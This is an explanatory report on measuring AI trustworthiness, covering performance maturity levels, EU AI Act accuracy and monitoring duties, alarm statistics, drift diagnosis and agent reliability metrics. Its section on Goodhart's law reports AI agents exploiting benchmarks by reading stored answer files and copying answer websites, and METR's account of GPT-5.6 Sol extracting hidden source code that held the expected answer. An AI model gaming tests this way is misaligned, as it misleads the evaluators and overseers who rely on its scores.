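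For performance characterisation, the levels are:

| Level | What is known about performance |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, or it is unknowable |
| 2 | Performance on at least one similar task |
| 3 | Performance on the task itself, measured systematically, with at least one estimate of uncertainty |
| 4 | All relevant aspects of performance, with well-understood uncertainty, and how well people do when using the system |

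By this standard, a medical assistant tested only on its own could reach level 3 at most. Level 4 would require a study of its users, like the one by Bean and colleagues.

A system can reach a high level even if it performs poorly, because the levels reflect how well its performance is known. A triage score that misses two thirds of cases could reach level 4 if the hospital had measured its failures thoroughly. The model also leaves the choice of metrics to its users. Steinmetz and colleagues consider level 4 aspirational for most systems and say that a lower level is often the right target, since a nuclear non-proliferation analyst needs more assurance than a curious student. The model is therefore more useful for finding gaps in the evidence than for deciding which gap to fill first.

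Flanagan and colleagues list 13 ways in which a metric itself can fail, rate the probability and impact of each, and give a remedy. Three rate high on both: inputs that have drifted away from the data used to set up the metric, incomplete records of how the bank defines the metric and who is responsible for it, and the departure of staff who know why the bank chose it. Only the first is a statistical problem. For the other two, they recommend a central register of metrics, with a named person responsible for each metric and a written reason for choosing it.

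Experts at one bank based the ratings on their judgement of its own uses of generative AI, not on counts of actual failures. But the two staffing problems probably occur elsewhere. If nobody remembers why an alarm goes off at 0.2, the team can't tell whether that threshold is still right after the system changes.

### What the EU AI Act requires

EU law will require some operators to justify their choice of metrics. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets accuracy requirements for *high-risk* systems. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain, a system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as education, law enforcement and public services. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs third-party assessment under the EU product laws in Annex I. They expect an AI melanoma detector to qualify as a medical device, and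 the triage score might too. The forecasting system and the invoice assistant probably wouldn't be high-risk unless they were used for a purpose listed in Annex III.

Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market. Article 15, in the European Commission's text, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout the system's life. The provider must state the accuracy metrics and levels in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and must resist attempts to manipulate it, including inputs designed to cause mistakes. If it keeps learning after release, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operations. This could happen in triage if alerts led doctors to record more sepsis and the score then learned from those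 records.

Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires the technical documentation to explain why the performance metrics are appropriate for the system, report its accuracy for the specific groups it is meant to serve, and include the plan for monitoring it after release. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, in proportion to the risks. For certain high-risk systems, financial institutions that already have internal governance rules under EU law can build this monitoring into their existing arrangements.

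The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation from the European Parliament and the Council, changed several of the dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026.

| Requirement | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15 and Annex IV, for uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15 and Annex IV, for products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
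| Article 72 on monitoring after release | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general start date of August 2026 still stands, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists the monitoring duty as in force since then. The duty's practical effect is unclear for now because Article 72 requires providers to monitor whether high-risk systems comply with requirements that don't yet apply, and the Omnibus also postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk.

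Systems on the market before the new dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. But high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The Act doesn't name a metric or a minimum score. The Commission explains that "accuracy" here means a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, not the share of correct answers. Recital 74, in the Commission's text, adds that the appropriate level depends on the intended purpose and the state of the art. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues say this leaves the provider to choose which metrics to use, how to balance them, which data to measure them on and what result is good enough. A European standard on accuracy and robustness is being prepared, but the researchers expect it to describe procedures and leave the hard judgements to providers and, eventually,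 enforcement agencies.

In most cases providers can assess their own compliance, so a weak metric with a confident justification might go unchallenged for a long time. A provider could make its justification easier to check by including the list of failures and their consequences, the results of replay and fault injection, and the failures for which it has no metric. The Act doesn't explicitly require any of these as evidence that a metric is appropriate. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, three months before the requirements for Annex III systems begin to apply.

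## How are several metrics combined into one decision?

Operators use their short list of metrics to make two kinds of decisions. A few times a year, they decide whether to release a new version of a system or keep the current one. Every day or week, they decide whether the latest readings call for action. They can delay a release to run more tests, but they have to make monitoring decisions with the data they already have.

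### Releasing a system, or keeping it

Suppose a new version of the invoice assistant is ready, and the company has set a minimum for each of five test results:

| Test result | Minimum | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoices with correct advice | 95% | 98% |
| Harmless documents that raise no alarm | 95% | 98% |
| Test invoices where changing the supplier's country leaves the advice unchanged | 98% | 99% |
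| Correct answers kept when a user insists they are wrong | 90% | 97% |
| Attacks that fail | 99% | 60% |

The plain average is 90.4%, so a company that released any version averaging at least 90% would release this one, even though four in ten attacks succeed. In a plain average, a point gained on any other test makes up for a point lost on attacks. Giving attacks half the total weight would lower the average to 79% and block the release, so the decision depends on how someone chose the weights.

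Minimum requirements block a new version that misses any one of them, however well it does on other metrics. But every version that meets all the minimums passes, whether barely or by a wide margin, so the minimums can't be used to choose between two passing versions.

A long list of requirements can also block good versions by chance. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how the music service Spotify decides whether to release a change it has tested on some of its users. Spotify releases the change only if at least one target metric improves, every *guardrail* metric shows no decline beyond a set margin, no metric gets significantly worse, and the experiment passes its quality checks. If each of ten independent guardrail tests has an 80% chance of passing a harmless change, all ten pass only about 11% of the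 time ($0.8^{10}$).

A change that damages one metric still has to pass that metric's test, so adding guardrails doesn't make it easier for a harmful change to get through. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore keep the significance level of the guardrail tests unchanged and lower each test's chance of wrongly failing a harmless change. With ten guardrails and an overall target of 20%, each test can wrongly fail a harmless change only about 1.8% of the time, which takes roughly 2.3 times as much data. Less extra data is needed if the guardrail metrics tend to move together.

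The company could instead have a person decide from the whole profile of results. That person would notice the 60% at once and could consider what the assistant is allowed to do. Resisting 60% of attacks might be acceptable if the assistant only sorted invoices into spending categories, but not if it recommended payments.

*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for profiles over a single maturity scale, based on 18 interviews about the use of generative AI in software engineering. Its profile has eight dimensions, and a higher level isn't always better, because the safeguards should fit the AI's authority. The paper leaves it to future work to test whether a better fit makes systems more trustworthy. A weakness of profiles is that a reviewer facing a deadline can find reasons to excuse the 60%.

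It makes sense to apply minimum requirements first and compare only the versions that pass. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety and security in AI agents, recommends this order. It sets hard limits on catastrophic events and rule violations, and a minimum for how much of the agent's behaviour auditors can check. Within those limits, the operator looks for the best success rate, speed and cost. For safety-critical uses, the survey suggests, as a rule of thumb, a catastrophic event rate below 0.1% in high-risk tests. By the earlier rule for tests with no failures, showing this takes about 3,000 independent tests without a catastrophe.

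Qi and colleagues also advise operators to keep the results of stress tests, such as attacks and unfamiliar inputs, separate from ordinary results. If the company pooled 950 ordinary invoices with 50 attacks, the new version would score (931 + 30)/1,000 = 96.1%. Adding another 950 ordinary invoices would raise the score to 97.0% without making the assistant any harder to fool.

Their release process has three stages, each with its own limits, so an agent can't pass just because it "wins on average". The operator first replays past failures, then runs simulated stress tests, and finally tries the agent on live traffic, either without letting it act or on only a small share of requests. A violation in the last stage automatically restores the old version. The operator repeats the replay tests after every change to the model, its memory settings or its tools, so they also help decide whether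 to keep a system.

### One alarm among many

A company that watches 20 independent signals, each with a 5% weekly false alarm rate, will get at least one false alarm in 64% of weeks when nothing is wrong. In a year with no real problems, that is about 33 weeks with false alarms to investigate.

Waiting for every detector to agree goes too far the other way. Five independent detectors that each catch 80% of failures will all go off in only $0.8^5$ = 33% of failures. Rules between these extremes do better, as the figures for five such detectors show:

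| Raise an alarm when | Failures caught | Healthy weeks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any detector goes off | 99.97% | 22.6% |
| At least two go off | 99.3% | 2.3% |
| At least three go off | 94.2% | 0.1% |
| All five go off | 32.8% | Under 0.001% |

These results assume that the five detectors are independent. If they always went off together, every rule would catch 80% of failures and raise a false alarm in 5% of healthy weeks.

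An operator who wants to respond to any single signal can limit false alarms by making each signal harder to trigger. The *Bonferroni correction* does this by dividing the acceptable overall false alarm rate by the number of signals. If the acceptable rate is 5% and there are 20 signals, each signal is allowed a rate of 0.25%. The chance of at least one false alarm is then at most 5%, whether or not the signals are independent.

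A stricter threshold makes the alarm less sensitive. If a signal's random variation is bell-shaped, a failure that triggers the alarm 80% of the time at the 5% level triggers it only 37% of the time at the 0.25% level. Getting back to 80% at the stricter level takes just over twice as much data.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. It sorts the 20 p-values and compares the smallest with 0.25%, the next with 0.5%, and so on up to 5%. It then finds the largest p-value within its limit and flags that signal and every signal with a smaller p-value. For independent signals, this keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged signals at or below 5%. It helps most when a failure affects many signals at once.

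Neither correction helps when a threshold's error rate is unknown. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring without drift. With 50 cases a day, a population stability index (PSI) threshold of 0.2 raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 cases it did so on about 12 days, and with 200 on fewer than two. Frequent false alarms are expected at 50 cases a day because chance alone gives an average PSI of about 0.18 when that many cases fall into ten bins. Singh also claims that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms from three other detectors, but the paper's detailed results show the same counts with and without it, so they are not evidence of how well the correction works.

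### Multiplying the evidence

Counting alarms gives strong and weak signals the same vote. Likelihood ratios weight them properly. In the earlier example, the invoice assistant gave markedly worse advice in 1% of weeks, and an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 16 raised the probability of a bad week to 14%. If an independent signal with the same ratio also goes off, the odds become

$$\frac{1}{99} \times 16 \times 16 = \frac{256}{99},$$

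which is a probability of 72%. If the other signal stays silent, its ratio is 0.21 and the probability is only 3.3%. An operator who looked at the alarm and ignored the silence would overestimate the risk by a factor of four.

A copy of the same signal adds nothing. It goes off whenever the original does, so the probability stays at 14%. To cover every case between a copy and an independent signal, the operator has to ask how informative the second alarm $A_2$ is once the first alarm $A_1$ has gone off:

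$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(A_1 \mid \text{failure})}{P(A_1 \mid \text{healthy})} \times \frac{P(A_2 \mid A_1, \text{failure})}{P(A_2 \mid A_1, \text{healthy})}.$$

Suppose that among weeks when $A_1$ goes off, $A_2$ also goes off in 90% of the bad ones and 50% of the healthy ones. The last ratio is then 1.8, and the two alarms together give a probability of about 23% that the week is bad. This is much closer to the figure for copies than to the figure for independent signals.

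To measure how dependent two signals are, the operator should look at healthy and bad periods separately. Over the whole record, two good monitors will be correlated simply because both respond to failures, and that correlation is harmless. In 1,000 healthy days, two independent monitors that each have a daily false alarm rate of 5% should both go off on about 2.5 days. If they both went off on 25 days, about half of the first monitor's false alarms fell on the same days as the second's. In only 100 healthy days, the expected number of joint alarms is 0.25, so seeing none is weak evidence of independence.

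Real failures are usually too rare to count in the same way, so the operator can inject faults and record which signals respond together. Tracing where each signal gets its data also helps. In a hospital, one broken laboratory feed may cause both a rise in missing values and a fall in the average triage score.

A signal can also depend on its own past values. *Detection of data drift and outliers affecting machine learning model performance* (2020) warns that the false alarm problem in repeated testing gets worse when data windows overlap. A 28-day average updated weekly shares three quarters of its data with the previous one, so a second alarm the following week only weakly confirms the first.

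### Evidence from live systems

Field evidence on combining signals is scarce. Monitoring in radiology often relies on informal user feedback, audits after the fact and reports of harm, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*.

*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes two Instagram systems at Meta that predicted whether users would click on recommended posts. Each had at least 20,000 input features. Meta originally alerted engineers when the share of cases with a recorded value for any feature fell by more than 30%. This produced so many false alarms that the engineers silenced the alerts and eventually abandoned the method.

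Many of the features were nearly duplicates. For example, separate features might record whether someone had watched a video for one, two or five seconds. The researchers grouped correlated features, averaged six statistics within each group and compared each day's results with earlier days. When they set the threshold to catch 90% of failures, the share of alerts that were correct was 2.9 times as high as with an existing method in one system and 1.3 times as high in the other.

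The improvement supports grouping dependent signals, but its size is uncertain because each system had about a month of daily data, and the first had only about five to ten bad days, depending on the definition of failure.

Grouping also helped diagnose problems. One model had been performing badly for several days, and nobody could find the cause because most of its more than 10,000 features looked abnormal in some way. The most abnormal group contained many audio features, which pointed to a bug in the sound.

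### What a pattern of signals can reveal

An operator with only a few signals can also learn from which ones have moved and which haven't.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs shifted, calibration intact | A new mix of cases that the model still handles | Investigate the source of the shift |
| Inputs and ranking stable, probabilities too high or too low | Outcomes have become more or less common for the same inputs | Recalibrate on recent cases |
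| Inputs stable, accuracy falling | The relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, or staff record outcomes differently | Check the outcome records, then restrict use until a corrected model is ready |
| One group alone affected | A local cause, such as new equipment or a change in how one clinic records data | Restrict use for that group and fix the cause |
| Answers to fixed test prompts changed, test scores lower | Someone has changed the model or its settings | Roll back to the previous version |

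A case in *A global log for medical AI* (2025) fits the first row. In mid-2023, monitoring at the Israeli provider Clalit Health Services found a shift in one laboratory value used by a model that predicts hospital admissions. Clalit compared the model's predictions with and without a correction for the shift. According to the paper, the shift could have affected the final score if the model had relied more heavily on that value. Retraining the model immediately would have taken more work than such a minor fault justified.

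The patterns suggest what to investigate, but they aren't proof. *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors* (2020) gives examples in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changes but the error rate does not. Stable accuracy doesn't show that the inputs are stable either. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* reports that performance was a poor proxy for drift.

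Often the inputs and the accuracy change together, and the operator needs to know how much of the decline each cause explains. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, start from a standard way to split the rise in the average error:

$$E_1[Z_1] - E_0[Z_0] = \underbrace{E_1[Z_0] - E_0[Z_0]}_{\text{changed inputs}} + \underbrace{E_1[Z_1 - Z_0]}_{\text{changed relation}}.$$

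$Z_0$ and $Z_1$ are the error rates for a given type of case before and after the change, while $E_0$ and $E_1$ are averages over the old and new mix of cases. In the earlier example, the invoice assistant's error rate rose from 30% to 42% when new suppliers' share of invoices grew from half to 80%, although it did no worse on either type of supplier. If the error rate had instead risen to 48%, the new mix would explain 12 points of the rise, and the other 6 would come from the assistant doing worse on the same types of invoice.

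The calculation needs an old error rate for every type of case. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) therefore compares the relation between inputs and outcomes only on cases common to both periods, and counts poor performance on rare or unseen cases separately. In credit scoring, *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) tests for a change in the mix of borrowers, then for a wider shift in inputs, and attributes whatever remains to the model. That last step is risky because an error in recording defaults would also be attributed to the model.

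Singh and colleagues extended the split to find the groups most affected. They examined a model for predicting hospital readmissions that was moved from an academic hospital to one serving mainly disadvantaged patients. Average accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points, but it fell by 15.4 points in a group that made up 42% of the new patients. The tests flagged the number of emergency visits, which the researchers found the two hospitals extracted differently from their records. Once they corrected this, changes in the inputs no longer caused a significant drop in any group.

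In another experiment, they took a model that predicted health insurance coverage in Nebraska and applied it to Louisiana. Retraining it for everyone raised its AUROC from 0.69 to 0.73, but made it worse for some people. Updating it only for the affected group, using only the variables that the tests had flagged, gave 0.75. The uncertainty ranges for 0.73 and 0.75 overlap, so the better reason to prefer a targeted update is that it doesn't change the model for other groups. Both experiments compared places rather than periods, so they don't show how well the method works on gradual change.

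### Matching the response to the evidence

A costly response needs stronger evidence than a cheap one. In the earlier example, where catching a bad week early saved £20,000, an investigation was worthwhile above a 10% probability of failure. If sending every payment to a person for a week costs £10,000 and prevents the same loss, it is worthwhile only when the probability of failure is above 50%.

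| Evidence | Probability of failure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm, the other signal silent | 3.3% | Keep watching |
| Two alarms from copies of one signal | 14% | Investigate |
| Two alarms from independent signals | 72% | Restrict payments |

If the operator mistook the copies for independent signals, it would spend £10,000 on a restriction with an expected benefit of about £2,800.

The cause of a problem matters as much as its probability. Rolling back works when an update caused the problem, but it won't help if a new strain of bacteria has changed what a patient's readings mean, because the older version of the triage score was trained on data from even earlier patients.

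Retraining can help in such a case. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals, found that updating models when a monitor detected drift significantly improved their performance during the COVID-19 pandemic. But retraining is a bad response to a broken data feed. Shankar and colleagues explain that a model retrained on corrupted audio features would do badly again once engineers fixed the audio. The operator should rule out a data fault before retraining.

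When outcomes arrive late, the operator may have to act on indirect signals. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate clinical AI, recommends combining these signals with regular checks on newly collected cases. For example, a hospital could restrict the use of a risk score if it detects both drift and a sudden change in predicted risks, then use a sample of confirmed diagnoses to decide whether to retrain the model.

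Some events are serious enough to act on without doing the calculation. If the invoice assistant recommends paying an account on a list of known frauds, the company should block the payment immediately and investigate afterwards. Qi and colleagues suggest watching for early signs, such as refused permissions and unusual tool use, as well as reports of harm, which come later.

The company should also decide in advance what evidence would justify lifting a restriction. An absence of alerts isn't enough, because the restriction itself may have stopped them. If people must now approve each payment, a fall in payments to fraudulent accounts shows that the reviewers are catching them, not that the assistant has stopped recommending them. Before removing the reviewers, the company needs to check the assistant's own recommendations, including those it makes during new test attacks.

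## Why does no single metric capture trustworthiness?

A company choosing between two invoice assistants might want one number for how trustworthy each is. Several arguments suggest no such number exists, but some prove less than they seem to.

### Trust and trustworthiness

*Trust* is a user's belief that a system can do the job, together with a willingness to rely on it despite the risk. *Trustworthiness* is how far the system deserves that reliance for a particular task. People can trust a system more or less than its performance warrants.

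*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that estimated both users' trust and its own trustworthiness while people used it for hiring, financial and legal tasks. The researchers recorded 25 points at which the system got worse. The trust estimate was based on whether users accepted the answers and how they rated them, and in 16 of these cases it didn't change. The study had only 15 sessions, too few to establish how often people miss a decline, but it is a reason not to treat satisfaction ratings as a measure of trustworthiness.

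The chatbot also shows what a single number leaves out. It began every session by setting the system's trustworthiness to 0.925, the underlying model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Estimates of users' initial trust ranged from 0.540 to 0.746, so the software classified every user as too distrustful before the first exchange. If a user then found the reasoning sound but the sources weak, the software could only raise or lower one overall number.

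A general test score can also be a poor guide to performance on a particular task. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review, notes that an apparent difference between agents may be an interaction between agent and task, so the agent that scores higher may just be better suited to the tasks in the test.

### Equal accuracy, different failures

The simplest argument has three premises:

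1. Trustworthiness for a task depends on several properties, such as accuracy, calibration and resistance to attack.
2. Two systems can match on one property and differ on another.
3. A metric of one property gives those two systems the same value.

A metric that measures only one property can't capture trustworthiness. For example, a forecaster that always gives the base rate is calibrated but can't tell likely events from unlikely ones.

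Accuracy alone doesn't capture trustworthiness either, because it doesn't measure consistency. Suppose two assistants each get 60% of invoices right. The first gets the same invoices right on every run, while the second has an independent 60% chance of getting each invoice right on each run.

| | Same invoices every time | 60% chance each time |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 60% | 60% |
| Invoices with at least one success in five attempts | 60% | 99% |
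| Invoices with five successes in five attempts | 60% | 8% |

The second assistant is better if the company can recognise a right answer and retry until it gets one. Otherwise the first is easier to manage, because staff can learn which invoices it gets wrong and handle those themselves. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends reporting all three rates because each measures something different.

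Invented examples are not enough to support the second premise, because if the properties nearly always rose and fell together in real systems, one could stand in for the rest.

### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested this on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They defined twelve metrics in four groups, based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

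| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on repeated runs, same types of action, same order of actions, similar use of resources |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept after technical faults, after changes in data formats and tool interfaces, and after rewording |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation, severity of the violations |

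The researchers used two benchmarks. GAIA tests general assistants on tasks that involve web browsing and files, and the study used 165 of these tasks. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the study used only the 26 tasks that had passed a check for errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, caused tools to fail and asked each agent how confident it was in its result. Another language model searched the logs for violations.

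For a task with an observed success rate of $\hat p$, outcome consistency is $(2\hat p - 1)^2$. Over five runs, five successes or five failures score 1, and four successes score 0.36. Outside readers spotted a mistake in the preprint's original formula, which gave zero unless all five outcomes matched. The corrected formula still tends to score too high with so few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score zero, but averages 0.2 over five runs.

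Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Calibration improved, but on GAIA the agents got no better at telling their own successes from their failures. Most agents handled technical faults well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. According to Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA*, the most consistent agent scored 0.72 for consistency but solved only 34.7% of the tasks, while one that solved 74.7% scored 0.63.

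An agent can be highly accurate and still judge its own performance poorly. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested five OpenAI coding agents on CORE-Bench, where accuracy had reached its ceiling. The agents greatly underestimated their own success and struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones.

However, the properties are less independent than these findings suggest. Across the 15 agents in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of 0.92. Part of this correlation comes from the method, because the overall score includes predictability, measured as one minus the Brier score. For an agent that always states 100% confidence, this equals its accuracy. Consistency correlates much more weakly with accuracy, at 0.54.

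The scale also makes reliability seem to improve more slowly, because the lowest overall score is already 0.69, which leaves little room to rise. The agent ranked last for reliability has an error rate of 83.3%, while the agent ranked first has an error rate of 25.4%, which is 70% lower. The first-ranked agent's shortfall from perfect reliability is 58% smaller, at 0.13 compared with 0.31. This compares agents rather than dates, but it suggests a smaller gap between improvements in accuracy and reliability than the raw scores do.

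In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give three reasons why they could be wrong. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective, progress in reliability isn't necessarily slow just because it is slower than progress in accuracy, and reliability might stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. They think accuracy would have to reach 99.9% to 99.999% for that to happen in high-stakes work without human review.

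The argument from independent properties therefore holds. Accuracy still gives a fair first estimate of an agent's overall reliability, but it is a poor guide to the agent's consistency and its ability to recognise its own mistakes.

### Requirements that conflict

Fairness impossibility theorems show that when base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect, a system can't both be calibrated within each group and have equal error rates across groups. If trustworthiness includes requirements like these, no system can fully meet all of them under those conditions.

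Conflict between requirements doesn't rule out a single score. Buyers rank houses even though no house can be both the largest and the cheapest in town. A score could measure how close each system comes to meeting every requirement, if someone decides how much of one requirement to give up for another. The conflict therefore adds little to the case against a single score unless that decision is itself a problem.

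Many conflicts between metrics are also practical rather than mathematical. A detector of forged invoices usually has to raise more false alarms to catch more forgeries, but better records of supplier accounts could help it catch more with fewer false alarms. Other conflicts depend on how the system is used. Rabanser and colleagues consider consistency essential for an agent that writes code in an automated process, but a brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would be a bad one.

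### How weights decide the ranking

Suppose the company scores two assistants on accuracy and on resistance to attack, which is the share of attacks that fail.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Resistance to attack | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Score with weights of 70% and 30% | 0.845 | 0.835 |
| Score with weights of 50% and 50% | 0.775 | 0.825 |

A wins with the first set of weights and B wins with the second, although neither assistant has changed. If $w$ is the weight on accuracy, the scores are equal when

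$$0.95w + 0.60(1-w) = 0.85w + 0.80(1-w), \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

If a combined score gives accuracy twice the weight of resistance, a one-point gain in accuracy makes up for a two-point loss in resistance. Every weighted score sets trade-offs like this, and different weights can put different systems first. Test results can't determine the right weights, because those depend on how bad each failure is and for whom, so whoever picks them is making a value judgement.

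Equal weights aren't neutral either, because their effect depends on the units. Suppose the company measures resistance as the chance of withstanding ten independent attacks instead of one. A's resistance becomes $0.6^{10} = 0.006$ and B's becomes $0.8^{10} = 0.107$. With weights of 60% and 40%, B scores higher when the company measures resistance over one attack (0.83 to 0.81), but A scores higher over ten (0.57 to 0.55).

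The weights don't affect every ranking. An assistant with an accuracy of 0.90 and a resistance of 0.55 is worse than A on both measures, so it ranks below A whatever the weights. A company can also publish its weights so that others can challenge its judgement. But a buyer who sees only a score of 0.845 can't tell how the company weighted the two measures.

Rabanser and colleagues average three of their four groups with equal weights:

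$$R = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(R_{\text{consistency}} + R_{\text{predictability}} + R_{\text{robustness}}\right).$$

They leave safety out because an average could conceal rare disasters, and they recommend treating it as a hard limit instead. They also tell users to look at the individual metrics and to change the weights to suit the use. Two agents that tie at 0.76 on the tracker show why that advice matters:

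| | Tenth place | Eleventh place |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 27.6% | 46.7% |
| Consistency | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Predictability | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Robustness | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Tasks with a rule violation | 16% | 3% |

Few companies would be indifferent between these two agents.

The separate safety score has a similar weakness because it multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity and subtracts the result from one. The second-place agent broke a rule in about 6% of tasks, with an average severity of about 0.53 on a scale up to 1, yet its safety score is 0.97.

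One criticism in a review of the preprint on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, is the lack of guidance on weighting the metrics. According to the review, harmful actions in financial services cost far more than unpredictable use of resources, but the default weights don't reflect this. The overall score may also count the same strength twice if some of the twelve metrics are correlated. Other concerns in the review are self-reported confidence, the language model that judges severity, and the reliance on two general-purpose benchmarks.

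The final paper acknowledges the limits of the judge and the benchmarks. It defends using self-reported confidence because ordinary users of commercial models have access to no other kind, but it leaves readers to choose the weights.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) avoids weights by keeping the metrics separate and setting a minimum for each before testing begins. Choosing a minimum is also a value judgement, but one that readers of the profile can see.

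### When a metric becomes a target

According to *Goodhart's law*, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A test score is useful because better systems usually get higher scores. But when developers train or select systems for the score, they favour anything that raises it, including changes that don't make the system better, so the score becomes a less reliable guide to quality.

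Suppose a developer tests ten versions of an invoice assistant. Nine give correct advice on 80% of real invoices and score 80% on the test. The tenth gives correct advice on only 70% of real invoices but scores 95% because it exploits a flaw in the test. If the developer chooses the version with the highest score, they will release the least accurate one.

How far Goodhart's law applies to a metric depends on how easily the score can rise without real improvement. A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster no reason to misreport a belief, although the forecaster could still benefit from choosing easy questions if the operator ignored difficulty. The law also applies to groups of metrics, because a developer can train a system on ten metrics as well as on one. It is therefore a better argument for hidden and regularly changed tests than for more metrics.

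Agents can exploit a test even if no developer intends it. The Princeton researchers found that agents could read the correct answers to GAIA tasks in a file stored with each task. In many cases, agents also went straight to a website with a copy of the answers. The researchers blocked both methods before producing their final results.

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, had a more serious case in June. It was measuring the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored these attempts:

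| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but this may understate Sol's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model for finding a flaw in the test instead of for the skill the test was designed to measure. Excluding the attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Such tasks were already scarce, with only five of the 228 taking 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

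The choice also affects how Sol compares with other models. At 11.3 hours, it is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. At 270 hours, it would be far above the 16-hour minimum METR gave for Claude Mythos Preview.

METR considered none of the three values robust. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. OpenAI supplied some of those scores and had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

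### If a decision needs one ranking

There is still a good argument for combining the metrics into a single score. A company that can buy only one assistant has to rank them somehow. If it knows how often each failure will happen and what it will cost, it can add up the expected losses and choose the assistant with the lowest total. The costs then determine the weights, so nobody has to pick them by taste.

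Suppose the company processes 10,000 ordinary invoices a month, each mistake costs £20 and each successful attack costs £5,000. Assistant A makes 500 mistakes and 40% of attacks on it succeed, while Assistant B makes 1,500 mistakes and 20% of attacks on it succeed.

| Attacks per month | Expected loss with A | Expected loss with B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | £30,000 | £40,000 |
| 20 | £50,000 | £50,000 |
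| 40 | £90,000 | £70,000 |

The two assistants tie at 20 attacks a month, but the method clearly ranks them at any other number. It requires three things that many uses don't provide.

The company has to know the costs and accept putting them on one scale. That is reasonable for £20 corrections, but harder to justify for a delayed sepsis treatment, or when one group bears the losses and another gets the savings. Sometimes a rough range is enough. For example, with ten attacks a month, A is the better choice as long as a successful attack costs less than £10,000.

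The company also has to know which cases the system will handle. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this is not yet possible for general-purpose agents, which can encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance. Even the definition of failure is unclear, since an agent can reach the right result in an unsafe way.

Finally, the company's choice must not change how others behave. If the company sees ten attacks a month and picks A, attackers may discover that 40% of their attempts succeed and send more. If they send more than 20 a month, B becomes the better choice.

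All three conditions can hold when mistakes are frequent, minor and reversible, and nobody profits from them. An assistant that only sorts invoices into spending categories is an example. Triage can come close if doctors agree on how many false alerts one more detected case is worth. The objection succeeds in such uses, and the company should rank systems by expected loss.

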